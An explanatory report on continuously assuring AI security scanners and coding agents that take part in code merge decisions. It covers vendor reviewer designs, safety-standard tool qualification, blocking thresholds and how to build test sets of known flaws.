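# Continuous assurance of AI coding agents and automated security scanners in software delivery pipelines

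## How AI scanners and coding agents take part in merge decisions

Continuous assurance of an AI security scanner means checking, for as long as a software team uses the scanner, whether the team still has good reason to rely on it. This matters because teams now use tools built on language models to check proposed code for security flaws and help decide whether that code goes into a product. Such a tool can give different results when it scans the same code twice, and its supplier can change the underlying model without notice, so a successful trial is weak evidence of how well the tool will work months later.

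Most teams keep their code in a repository, a shared store that records every version, on a hosting service such as GitHub or GitLab. To change the product, a developer edits a copy and then asks to merge the edits into the main version. This request is called a pull request on GitHub and a merge request on GitLab. It contains the diff (the lines added and removed), a description and any discussion that follows. Opening it starts continuous integration (CI), a set of automatic jobs that build the program, run its tests and scan it. The merge gate then determines whether the change is merged, waits or goes back to its author. The repository's owners set the gate's rules, usually a number of reviewer approvals and a list of checks that must pass. A scanner can directly affect the decision if it can fail a required check or give an approval that counts. Otherwise it only leaves comments, and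 people can merge the change without addressing them.

The author of a change may be a coding agent, an AI system that writes and submits code. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes how a person delegates a task to Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, which then opens a pull request, pushes its changes and requests a review. Developers can now generate code far faster than their teams can review it, according to *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026). Claude Ship is a set of reviewing agents that Anthropic launched in beta in November 2026. Copilot also reviews code, and by March it accounted for more than one in five reviews on GitHub, according to the company's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Since August, GitHub (2026) has let Copilot automatically review pull requests that bots write, including those from its own cloud agent. One company's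 AI can therefore both write and review a change, and the reviewer may not catch the kinds of mistakes the author makes.

### Rule-based scanners and AI scanners

A rule-based scanner applies fixed rules to code without running it, a method called static application security testing (SAST). GitHub's SAST tool, CodeQL, builds a model of the code and queries it for patterns of vulnerability, as Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* explains. For example, if a search page puts a visitor's words directly into a database query, an attacker can type database commands instead of search terms (SQL injection). A rule can catch this flaw by looking for any path that takes user input to a query without cleaning it first.

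An AI scanner works without a list of such patterns. Its harness, the software around the model, sends the model the diff with some instructions, often lets it open other files, and collects the flaws it reports. The advantage is in finding flaws that match no pattern, such as GitLab's (2026) example of a user who reaches another person's data by changing an ID. Every line of the code is valid, and whether the access is wrong depends on the user's permissions, which the code may not record anywhere.

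AI scanners also check code in languages that the rules do not cover. When GitHub announced its AI detections in March, Help Net Security's *GitHub just made it much harder to ship a vulnerable pull request* (2026) reported early coverage of shell scripts, Dockerfiles, Terraform files and PHP. It also reported 170,000 findings in 30 days of internal testing and more than 80% positive feedback from developers. The feedback figure does not account for flaws the scanner missed, because developers can rate only the findings they receive.

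In a comparison published in September, GitLab (2026) rates the older, rule-based scans as cheaper and more repeatable than AI scans. It puts a rule-based scan at fractions of a cent, while an AI scan is a paid call whose price grows with the amount of code and is hard to forecast. GitLab sells both kinds, which makes the comparison less self-serving than most, though it offers no measurements. Prices can vary widely even within one product. The three tiers of Copilot's code review had median costs of $0.19, $1.18 and $7.90 per review in GitHub's tests, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026).

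A rule-based scanner gives repeatable results, but it will miss a flaw every time if it has no rule for it. Because the scanner is repeatable, a test result stays true until someone changes its rules or version, and a team can usually pin both. An AI scanner's results vary between identical runs, and a hosted one may not let users pin a version.

### One change through Cloudflare's reviewer

Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering and protecting websites, has built an AI reviewer with real power over whether code is merged. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes it in unusual detail. Suppose an engineer there changes 40 lines in two files, one of them in the folder that handles logins.

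Before passing the change to any model, the harness removes lock files (which pin the exact versions of outside packages), copied-in dependencies, compressed assets and most generated code as noise. The AI reviewers therefore don't receive lock file changes, so another tool has to check those files for swapped package versions. The harness also assigns each merge request a risk tier based on size and file path.

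| Tier | Which changes | AI agents | Runs in 30 days | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines in up to 20 files | Coordinator and one general reviewer | 24,529 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines in up to 20 files | Four, including code quality and documentation | 27,558 | $0.67 |
| Full | Anything larger, or any file whose path looks security-sensitive | Seven or more, including security | 78,611 | $1.68 |

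A forty-line change would normally go to the lite tier, but this one gets a full review because it is in the login folder. Since the routing depends on file paths, a ten-line edit that weakens an access check in a file with a harmless-sounding name would go to the trivial tier, which has no security specialist. Nearly a fifth of all runs were in that tier.

In a full review the coordinator, itself an AI agent, launches up to seven specialist reviewers at once, each in its own session with its own prompt. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules, and the upkeep of the instruction file that coding agents read. The security prompt lists what to flag, including injection, authorization bypasses and hard-coded secrets. It also lists what to ignore, such as theoretical risks that need unlikely preconditions, or problems in code that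 the change doesn't affect. Cloudflare attributes most of the value to this second list, because without it developers get so many speculative warnings that they learn to dismiss them. An empty report from this reviewer therefore means only that it found nothing it was told to flag, and the code may still have flaws it was told to ignore.

Specialists report each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion. The coordinator merges duplicates, drops findings that look speculative or false, and reads the source code when it is unsure. This step can discard a real flaw that a specialist reported. The coordinator then applies a rubric. It approves a change that has only suggestions, or some warnings that do not threaten production. If several warnings together suggest a pattern of risk, it withdraws any earlier approval. A single critical finding or any risk to production safety blocks the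 merge. Cloudflare deliberately designed the rubric to favor approval, so a single warning in an otherwise clean change does not block the merge.

If the security reviewer reports that new login code skips a permission check and rates the finding critical, the gate blocks the merge. The engineer can push a fix, and the next run starts from the earlier findings and closes those that no longer apply. The engineer can also reply to a finding. The system treats it as resolved if the reply is "won't fix" or "acknowledged", while "I disagree" sends the engineer's reasons to the coordinator, which may accept them or keep the finding open. If a hotfix can't wait, a human reviewer can comment "break glass" to force an approval regardless of what the AI found.

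In April 2026 the coordinator ran on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4 by default, and the security reviewer on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.3 Codex. When a provider is overloaded, the harness falls back to the previous generation in the same family, from Opus 4.7 to 4.6 or from Sonnet 4.6 to 4.5. After two minutes it sends one request to the newer model to check whether it has recovered. Staff can also use a central setting to change any reviewer's model or disable a whole provider, in which case running jobs switch away from that provider within five seconds. Teams that use the reviewer load its latest version by default. This is a sensible way to keep reviews running through an outage, but it also means that two merge requests an hour apart can go through different scanners under the same name, and the engineer who gets the approval may have no reason to notice.

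From March 10 to April 9, 2026, Cloudflare's system completed 131,246 runs on 48,095 merge requests in 5,169 repositories. Each merge request had about 2.7 runs because a new run starts whenever engineers push a fix. The median run took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average run cost $1.19. Staff used the emergency "break glass" override 288 times, on 0.6% of merge requests.

These figures measure use, speed, cost and friction, but not how well the system detects flaws. A reviewer that approved everything would be faster, and nobody would need to override it. The system also produced 159,103 findings, but Cloudflare does not report how many were real flaws or how many flaws it missed. Cloudflare writes that its security reviewer flags the highest proportion of critical issues, at 4%, but its own table shows a higher proportion for code quality. There, 6,460 of 74,898 findings were critical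 (8.6%), compared with 484 of 11,985 for security (4%). Cloudflare acknowledges that the reviewers struggle with bugs that depend on timing, cannot confirm that other systems have been updated to match a changed interface, and do not replace human review.

### What GitHub and GitLab let their scanners do

Cloudflare built its own system, but most teams will use what their hosting service offers. Both big services now run conventional and AI scanners side by side and give them different powers. On GitHub, a CodeQL finding of error, critical or high severity fails the code scanning check by default, though owners can change that threshold. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests* describes an AI scanner that runs on changes in languages CodeQL does not cover. The AI scanner's findings carry an "AI" label and cannot block a merge. Users do not need to pick a model, and GitHub warns that the supported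 languages and categories of flaw may change. GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026) listed a Copilot license and CodeQL's default setup as requirements in July, but the current documentation requires neither.

Copilot code review, a separate product from AI Scan, can approve pull requests, which AI Scan cannot. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) reports that, since September, owners can let it submit an approval that counts toward the required number. The option is off by default, and new commits cancel the approval. GitHub estimates that the three review tiers caught 57%, 61% and 67% of issues in its tests, as Help Net Security reports, so even the most thorough tier missed about a third. Because these are the vendor's own estimates and cover all kinds of bugs, they are a poor guide to security recall (the share of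 real security flaws that the tool reports).

GitLab recommends running the rule-based scanner on every commit and keeping AI review for the merge request. Its AI scanner is still in beta. According to GitLab's *Security Review Flow*, a person starts the scan by hand, and the tool requests changes if it finds a critical or high-severity issue. It never approves a merge request, even when it finds nothing, and its findings do not count toward the project's approval policies. The documentation warns that the tool can read only a limited amount, so it may not fully cover a large change, and that an empty report does not prove a change secure. GitLab's marketing is more confident than its documentation. Its September comparison says AI scanners confirm a flaw by generating a working exploit, but the July announcement of GitLab's own tool describes only a validation pass that filters out likely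 false positives.

If a tool that can approve changes misses a flaw, the flawed change may be merged on that approval alone. If the tool can only object, the change still goes to a human reviewer, who may read it less carefully because a scanner has already checked it.

### Assurance, and three questions about a scanner

The final draft of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international vocabulary for this field, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". NIST, the US standards institute, adapts this definition and adds that the grounds come from methods that generate credible evidence. In the ISO vocabulary, a claim is a true-or-false statement that some property stays within limits for a stated time and under stated conditions, with a limit on the uncertainty. "Our AI scanner is good" gives no limits, time,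 conditions or uncertainty. A usable claim might be "Until March 1, in this configuration, the scanner will report at least 80% of injection flaws in our Python services, and we are 95% sure of it." The configuration includes everything that determines how a scan behaves, such as the model, provider route, harness version, prompt, settings, rules and the code that the scanner may read.

People at a merge gate tend to treat three questions as one: whether the code is safe, whether the scanner is good, and whether the scanner is still as good as when it was tested.

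A scan supplies only part of the evidence that a particular change is safe. A team can measure a scanner's record over many changes by running it on code whose flaws the team already knows, but even a scanner with an excellent record can miss the flaw in today's pull request. The discussion that follows is about whether a scanner is still as good as it was when the team tested it. That question rarely arises for a rule-based scanner with pinned rules and a pinned version, unless the codebase has come to include kinds of code that the rules never covered. For a system like Cloudflare's, it arises each time a provider fails, someone edits a prompt or a new harness version goes out.

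Established assurance practice was not written for hosted AI scanners. ISO/IEC/IEEE expressly excludes the vocabulary for assuring services operated on an ongoing basis, which includes these scanners. An assurance claim can still have conditions and an expiry date, but the date is hard to set when the supplier can change the conditions at any time.

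## Deciding what the merge gate will rely on the scanner for

A recall target with an expiry date is only part of an assurance claim. The claim also has to cover what the merge gate will do with the results, because a scanner that finds 60% of injection flaws can be useful for commenting on code but dangerous as the sole approver. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that test results count as assurance evidence only when a team ties them to a scoped claim, a configuration, a period and an intended decision. In the paper's experiment, applying a stricter policy to the same stored results changed the verdict on an AI code auditor from pass with exceptions to fail.

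### Writing the claim

A team could test this claim:

> From January 4 to March 1, 2027, configuration 14 of our scanner will report at least 80% of the SQL injection flaws, and at least 80% of the missing permission checks, that changes introduce into Python code in the payments and accounts repositories. At least a quarter of its high-severity findings will be real. We are 95% confident in each of these figures. The merge gate will block on high-severity findings. A person will still review every change, and the rule-based scanner will still run.

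Each flaw type has its own figure because an average can hide poor performance on one type. A scanner that finds 71 of 75 SQL injection flaws and 9 of 25 missing permission checks has an overall recall of 80%, but nobody should rely on it to find missing permission checks. Labelling each type with its number in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws (SQL injection is CWE-89), also helps different people classify the same flaw in the same way.

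The claim covers only flaws that a change introduces. If it also covered existing flaws, the scanner could reach its target by reporting old flaws in nearby code, which doesn't keep new ones out. The team lists repositories as well as a language because a scanner that handles a popular web framework's permission checks may not recognize a company's custom ones.

The claim includes a figure for real findings because the gate blocks on them. If the gate approved changes on a clean result, the claim would also need a rule for scans that do not finish. A crash, a timeout or a change too large for the model to read can leave an empty report, which the gate must not count as clean. The last sentence of the claim lists the checks that stay in place, because they determine what happens to a flaw the scanner misses.

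### What a silent failure does in each role

A scanner fails silently when it keeps running and returning normal-looking reports but finds fewer flaws. The harm depends on the scanner's role and on which other checks remain.

This example assumes 100 changes that each contain one flaw. A human reviewer finds half of the flaws that reach them, and code authors fix everything that blocks a merge but act on only half of the advisory comments. The last figure is realistic, since *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that code authors made changes after 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's AI reviewer. The scanner's recall then falls from 60% to 20% without anyone noticing.

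| Role | Where a missed flaw goes | Escapes at 60% recall | Escapes at 20% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory comments | To the human reviewer | 35 | 45 |
| Blocking on a finding | To the human reviewer | 20 | 40 |
| Approving on a clean result | Into the product | 40 | 80 |
| Replacing the human review | Into the product, with any other mistakes the reviewer used to catch | 40 | 80 |

With no scanner, 50 of the 100 flaws would escape. A scanner that comments or blocks can fail completely and leave the team no worse off than that, but one that approves changes can leave it much worse off. This protection depends on reviewers staying alert. If they trust clean reports and find only 30% of the flaws that reach them, blocking lets 28 flaws escape when the scanner works and 56 when it fails, which is again more than with no scanner. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk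 for this reason and warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

If the merge gate approves changes when the scanner finds nothing, people still review the flagged changes, so they keep some practice and can quickly take back the rest of the work. Replacing human review altogether is harder to undo. If the AI scanner replaces a rule-based scanner, what the team loses depends on how much the flaws they catch overlap. The AI scanner may find more flaws overall but miss some that the rules always caught. The team also loses a way to notice that the AI scanner may have got worse, because it can no longer see when the rules catch a flaw that the AI scanner misses.

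### How safety engineers decide how far to trust a tool

Standards for cars, aircraft and industrial controls include a procedure called tool qualification for tools whose errors could end up in the product. Qualifying a tool means gathering evidence that it is fit for a particular use. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework* (2021) explains that the tool's user is fully responsible for qualification and that the result holds only for a specific application. A supplier can help by providing documents and test reports, but cannot qualify the tool for the user.

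**Road vehicles.** In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues work through the 2011 edition of the standard of that name. ISO now has a third edition in draft. The procedure runs as follows:

1. List what the team uses the tool for.
2. Rate the tool impact of each use. It is TI1 if no tool error could put a fault into the product or let one through, and TI2 if one could or if nobody is sure.
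3. For each TI2 use, list the possible tool errors and the checks or restrictions that would detect or prevent them. High confidence in these measures gives a detection rating of TD1, medium confidence gives TD2, and anything less gives TD3.
4. Combine the ratings into a tool confidence level. TI1 or TD1 gives TCL1. For a TI2 use, TD2 gives TCL2 and TD3 gives TCL3. The name is misleading, because a higher level means that the team has less reason to trust the tool.
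5. At TCL1 the team can stop. At TCL2 or TCL3 it has to qualify the tool, as Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* confirms.

The four ways to qualify a tool are a record of successful use, an evaluation of how the supplier developed it, tests of the tool itself, and evidence that the supplier built it to a safety standard. The choice of method depends on the confidence level and on how dangerous a failure of the product would be.

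Slotosch and colleagues applied this to a real automotive toolchain with 37 tools and 136 uses. Eleven tools needed qualification at first. The team then added checks, most of which took little effort, such as having someone inspect a log of the compiler's settings, and ten of the eleven dropped to TCL1. Catching a tool's errors often takes less work than proving that it makes few. A scanner's misses are harder to catch, because a missed flaw leaves nothing in the report to inspect.

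In aviation, a tool needs qualification if it removes, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output, according to Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020). DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sorts such tools by three criteria, and its companion DO-330 sets out what each level of qualification involves. Criterion 1 covers tools that could insert an error into the software. Criteria 2 and 3 cover tools that could only fail to detect one. Criterion 3 applies when the team takes credit only for the check the tool performs, and criterion 2 applies when the team also uses the result to justify dropping or reducing some other check. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that aviation relies on several filters to catch errors, and that criterion 2 applies when a team removes one of them.

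FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) gives the resulting tool qualification levels (TQLs). Criterion 3 always leads to TQL-5, the lightest level. Criterion 2 leads to TQL-4 for the two most critical classes of software and TQL-5 for the rest. TQL-5 has 14 objectives, compared with 76 for TQL-1, and the team can treat the tool as a black box, without evidence of how the supplier made it. But for TQL-4, the team needs a description of everything the tool does, some detail about its architecture, and verification that the tool matches the description.

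**Industrial systems.** IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, divides tools into three classes (summarized in EL-Sayed, 2024, *IEC 61508*). T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can reach the running program. T2 tools support testing or verification and can miss a defect but not create one. The standard gives static analysis as an example of T2. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the program. The class does not depend on whether anything else would catch the tool's errors, and EL-Sayed criticizes the standard for not requiring a risk assessment of tools. The third edition is due to change this by rating both a tool's impact and the means of detecting its errors. IEC had the final text in June 2026.

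### The same scanner in two roles

None of these standards covers merge gates for ordinary software, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose an AI scanner blocks a merge when it finds a problem, and a person also reviews every change. The team then changes one setting so that a clean scan is the only approval a change needs.

| Standard | Blocks on findings, with human review | Clean result is the only approval |
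|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | TI2 and TD2, so TCL2 | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3 |
| DO-178C, most critical software | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | Criterion 2, TQL-4 |
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | T2 | T2 |
| IEC 61508, 2024 draft, highest safety impact | Lowest of four evidence levels | Third of four evidence levels |

The scanner, its model and its recall are the same in both columns. ISO 26262 and DO-178C distinguish the two cases because they take account of the checks around the tool, but the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not distinguish them. The middle column is rather generous. If reviewers find only half of what the scanner misses, a team can justify medium confidence at most, and the lowest evidence level in the IEC draft assumes that the review catches the scanner's errors.

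A scanner that also writes and pushes fixes moves to T3 and criterion 1, because it can now insert errors. A coding agent belongs there from the start. Forum for Aeronautical Software notes that aviation projects typically don't qualify the compiler, which can also insert errors, because tests of the finished software verify its output. By the same reasoning, a team can use an unqualified coding agent as long as something independent checks its changes. The team then relies more on those checks, so if it lets an AI scanner's clean result alone approve the agent's work, it would need to qualify the scanner more strictly.

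### What fails when the supplier hosts the tool

Tool qualification assumes that the user knows which tool is running. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes three cases in DO-330. If the version, requirements, environment and supporting data are all unchanged, the qualification stands. If only the environment has changed, the user has to show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool has changed, the user analyzes the impact and repeats the qualification work that the change affects. The qualification lapses unless the user shows that it still holds.

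Lupo and colleagues point out that the provider of a hosted model can swap it without changing its name, so the user may not know which case applies. Even when the provider announces a new model, an impact analysis is of little use, because nobody can trace a difference between two models' weights to the flaws that the new one will miss, so in practice the team has to rerun the whole test.

IEC 61508 requires users to qualify each new version of a tool. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) makes the same point about models that generate safety-critical code, and calls on regulators to research lighter ways to requalify fine-tuned versions. For a gate like Cloudflare's, which switches to an older model during an outage, it makes sense to test every model on the fallback list beforehand and make a separate claim for each.

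Varying outputs also mean that repeating a test cannot verify the scanner, as Zietsman notes. A team can still measure how often the scanner succeeds, so the claim above uses percentages and a confidence level, whereas a compiler's requirements would simply state what the compiler does.

At every level, DO-330 also has an objective to analyze the tool's known problems. A compiler's supplier can publish a numbered list of bugs, but a model's blind spots don't come in that form, so the user has to build the list from flaws the model missed.

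Pothon describes a way for a team to build trust in a tool. The team qualifies the tool at TQL-5, keeps all its other checks and records the results. If one of those checks never finds an error over a long period, the team can use that history to argue for dropping it. A team could use the same method to promote an AI scanner from commenting to approving. But the history applies only to the configuration that produced it, so if the supplier changes the model twice during that period, the record is split across three scanners.

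The black-box approach of TQL-5 carries over best because it needs nothing from the supplier. TQL-4 requires a description and architectural detail that a customer of a hosted model would find very hard to assemble. By aviation's standards, then, a team could make a case for using a hosted scanner to supplement other checks on critical software, but would struggle to make one for using it to replace them.

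Engineers have begun to apply these procedures to language-model tools. Di Miscio and Saracino (2026), in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, classify an AI reviewer that NVIDIA uses on written software requirements for vehicles. They split its operation into eight phases, of which five are deterministic, two are mixed and one depends mainly on the language model. For each phase, they ask what could go wrong and what would catch it. The tool cannot edit the requirements, and they forbid using it as the sole evidence that a requirement is adequate. On that basis, they rate it TI2 and TD1 and expect a classification of TCL1, which requires no qualification. The TD1 rating is the weak point because it depends on engineers and later activities catching what the model missed. A team copying this approach should measure how often that happens.

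In *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, Slotosch (2025) proposes AI tools for design, coding, testing and review, with very few human interventions. Static analysis and code coverage would check the tools' output. He describes the idea as mainly theoretical.

### When a finding should block a merge

Suppose a finding has probability $p$ of being real. If the gate blocks and the finding is false, the team pays $H$, the cost of a wrongful hold in people's time and delay. If the gate lets the change through and the finding is real, the team pays $E$, the cost of an escape. On average, blocking costs $(1-p)H$ and merging costs $pE$, so blocking is cheaper when

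$$pE > (1-p)H, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{H}{E+H}.$$

If an escape costs 20,000 and a wrongful hold costs 200, the gate should block when the probability that a finding is real exceeds 200/20,200, or about 1%. It should block even if 98 out of 100 such findings are false.

$E$ should be the average loss from letting the flaw past this gate. If a later check would catch half of these flaws before they did harm, $E$ falls to about 10,000 and the threshold doubles to 2%. The team should estimate $p$ from its own record for that type and severity of finding. A scanner's stated confidence is a poor substitute unless the team has compared it with what turned out to be true.

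Few developers would put up with 98 false alarms in every 100 blocks. They would soon start dismissing findings unread, including the real ones, and at a merge gate false alarms would then become a safety issue. Tool qualification mostly doesn't address this problem. For example, *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) treats a false alarm from its verification tool as extra effort rather than a safety issue.

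The rule can take this into account. Suppose each false alarm raises the chance that developers will dismiss each of the next 50 real findings by a tenth of a percentage point. That adds 0.001 × 50 × 20,000 = 1,000 to the cost of a wrongful hold, bringing it to 1,200 and raising the threshold from 1% to 5.7%. With these numbers, a team can't justify a very low threshold by arguing that an escape would be extremely costly. If an escape cost 2,000,000, the simple rule would set the threshold at 0.01%, but the corrected rule would set it at 4.8%, because each dismissed real finding would cost more too. The size of the effect here is a guess, and a team would have to estimate its own from how developers respond to findings.

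OpenAI has published a similar trade-off for its code reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues judge a possible finding by its expected net benefit, which in the notation used here is

$$pS - V - (1-p)F.$$

$S$ is the cost that a correct finding saves, $V$ is the cost of a person checking the finding, and $F$ is the damage from a false alarm. This rule adds $V$ to the blocking rule, and $V$ applies whether or not the finding is real. If checking costs 50, the 1% threshold becomes 1.2%. OpenAI chose to accept slightly lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people bypass a noisy tool. The probability that a finding is correct may also depend on who wrote the code. Authors made a change after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests, but after 46% of those on pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. The gap could come from worse comments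 or less diligent authors, but either way a team should keep separate figures for its coding agents.

Di Miscio and Saracino made the opposite choice and tuned their reviewer for recall, because missing a defect in a vehicle is worse than taking an unnecessary second look. Both choices are reasonable. A missed defect does more harm in a car, and engineers in a formal safety process are less free to dismiss findings than developers who want to merge quickly.

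A gate that approves on clean results should also favour recall, since a false alarm only sends the change to a person. Depending on its instructions, OpenAI's reviewer can report very few findings or very many, so one product could serve both purposes. However, each setting is a separate configuration and needs its own claim.

The blocking rule cannot justify such approvals, because a clean result contains no finding to assign a probability to. The team has to estimate how often clean results are wrong. Suppose 200 of 10,000 changes contain a flaw, and the scanner has 60% recall and raises false alarms on a tenth of the sound changes. It will return 8,900 clean results, 80 of them on flawed changes. If each flawed change that gets through costs 20,000, the average loss is about 180 per approval. A human review that finds half of the remaining flaws is therefore worth about 90 per change.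 If recall drops to 20%, the same review is worth about 178. A review that costs 120 is therefore worth buying at 20% recall but not at 60%, and the team cannot detect the drop from the clean reports, which look the same at either level.

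## Testing what the scanner finds and misses

To measure the scanner's recall and how often it raises false alarms, a team runs an adoption test before the merge gate starts to rely on it:

1. Take the flaw types from the claim. In the example claim these are SQL injection and missing permission checks in Python.
2. Collect flawed changes of each type, and clean changes to measure false alarms.
3. Label each flaw with its type, its place and the reason it is a flaw.
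4. Hide the labels from the scanner.
5. Run the scanner in exactly the configuration that the claim names.
6. Compare the findings with the labels, using a matching rule chosen beforehand.
7. Report the results separately for each flaw type.

The collected cases form the test set, and where they come from can affect the score as much as the choice of scanner.

### Where the cases come from

Public benchmarks are the easiest source of test cases because their cases are already collected and labeled, but the best-known ones are poor tests of an AI scanner. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) describes the OWASP Benchmark as about 2,740 artificial Java programs, and the Juliet suite as short programs with one type of flaw each. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that such cases may be in a model's training data, and that giveaway details let a model infer the type of flaw without analyzing the code.

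If a test case and its answer were in a model's training data, the model's score may reflect memory. Benchmark builders try to prevent this by using recent flaws, but those flaws are soon old enough to be in newer models' training data. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose security advisories from November 2025 to April 2026 for *VulnGym* because these came after the training cutoffs of the models they had in mind. According to *VulnBump* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5's training data runs to June 2026, so it could include all of those advisories. *JavaVulBench* (2026) deals with this by splitting its cases at each model's training cutoff and scoring the later ones separately.

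It isn't clear how much leakage inflates scores. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, found that models had no measurable advantage on Linux kernel flaws they could have seen in training. But the models were older and smaller, and the best scored only 52%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the result may not hold for current models. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) gave three models only the names of OWASP Benchmark cases, and they guessed no better than chance, but this test would not detect a model that recognizes the code itself.

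*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful current benchmark, and only 100 of its 250 tasks are public. The tasks use real open-source projects with newly planted flaws, and cover 185 flaw types and eight languages. An agent receives a project and a description of the threats the project faces, but no hint of what the flaw is, where it is, or how many places it appears in. The agent has an hour to find and repair the flaw, and passes only if the prepared attacks then fail and the program's normal functions still work.

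Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67% of single attempts, ahead of Muse Wonder (66%), Gemini 4 Argon (65%) and GPT-6 Astra (64%). Across all eleven agents, public and private scores differed by 2.7 points on average. Gemini 4 Argon led on the public tasks with 68% but scored 63% on the private ones, so even a small gap can change which agent ranks first. A team should be careful about applying these scores to a merge gate. An agent that finds a flaw but doesn't repair it correctly gets no credit, so the scores understate detection. But every task contains a flaw, and the benchmark doesn't count false alarms. It also covers only 16% of the known types of access-control weakness and can't cover a company's own permission system.

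Past vulnerabilities in the team's own code are much closer to what the scanner will face. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, built such a test at Airbnb from bug bounty reports, penetration tests and engineers' own tickets. They kept only vulnerabilities with a fix in the application code, because they could then check each label by confirming that the flaw was present just before the fix and gone just after. To test the review of code changes, they also had to find the pull request that introduced each flaw. An AI tool proposed candidates, one of the two researchers checked them by hand, and 40 cases remained. They excluded flaws that took several pull requests to introduce.

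On these 40 pull requests, GPT-5.5 found 21 flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 13 and Claude Opus 4.7 found 7. Newer models have replaced all three, but a scanner's score on whole repositories may still overstate how well it reviews pull requests. Sonnet 4.6 found 71% of flaws when it audited repositories that already contained them, with a prompt written for that task, compared with 32% on the pull requests. Opus 4.7 returned an empty report on 12 of the 40 pull requests without opening any files, mostly when the diff was small. A test set should therefore include a fair number of one-line changes.

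A test built from past vulnerabilities includes only the flaws that somebody found. At Airbnb, permission flaws were so overrepresented that Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri had to rebalance the sample. The flaws in such a test also got past whatever checks were running at the time. If one of those checks was a rule-based scanner, the test will make that scanner look worse than it is, because the flaws it stopped never became tickets.

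A team with too few vulnerabilities of its own to test a scanner with can use ones from open-source projects, though most public records don't yield a usable case. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) started with 19,325 high-severity vulnerabilities and could verify the fixing commit for 2,710. Fixes often include unrelated edits, and the changed line may not be the flawed one, since a developer can add the missing check somewhere else. Labels copied from such records are unreliable too. Zibaeirad and Vieira looked for their kernel samples in three widely used datasets, and about 31% of the samples they found there were labeled with the wrong flaw type.

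A team can create a supply of known flaws by writing flawed changes to its own code and never merging them. These flaws may be too easy to find, though, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *From Verdict to Diagnosis* that detection can depend heavily on how the flaws are made. They made 37 pull requests by reversing part of a real security fix, so that the diff visibly removed a protection, and another seven by keeping a fix but leaving out one of its checks. PRGuard, their own AI reviewer, named the right flaw in all 37 pull requests that removed a protection but in only three of the seven that left out a check. Seven is a small sample, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. So a team testing for missing permission checks should add new endpoints that never had a check, as well as delete existing checks. Flaws written by a language model may also resemble the textbook examples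 that models recognize best.

Only a sample of ordinary changes, reviewed by experts, shows how often flaws occur in the team's work and how often the scanner raises false alarms. The sample should include changes by coding agents in their usual proportion. (People wrote all 26 projects in Pellew and Raza's benchmark.) Measuring recall this way takes a lot of expert time. If 2% of changes contain a flaw, experts have to read about 3,000 changes to collect 60 flaws, and many more to collect 60 of each type. They will also miss some flaws, so the test will treat some flawed code as clean. Experts and scanners probably both miss subtle flaws more often, which makes measured recall too high.

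Because these sources have different biases, it makes sense to use several and score the scanner separately on each. For the example claim, a team could take every past flaw of the two types in the payments and accounts repositories, plant enough new ones to bring each type to 60, and sample 300 ordinary changes to measure false alarms. If the scanner finds the planted flaws far more often than the past ones, the planted ones are too easy to find.

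### Labeling the flaws and hiding the answers

Two people should label each case separately. In Ji and colleagues' benchmark, the first two reviewers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and a third, senior reviewer settled disagreements. One flaw can reasonably have several names, so Pellew and Raza list every acceptable type for each case. A scanner then doesn't lose credit for reporting an SQL injection under a neighboring number in the weakness catalogue.

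Missing permission checks are harder to label because there is no faulty line. Chen and colleagues label each one with the path that lacks the check and the evidence that it needs one, such as a similar endpoint that has it. They finalize the labels before grading starts, and if they later change one, they regrade every result that depends on it. Both rules make it less tempting to adjust a label after reading a persuasive wrong answer.

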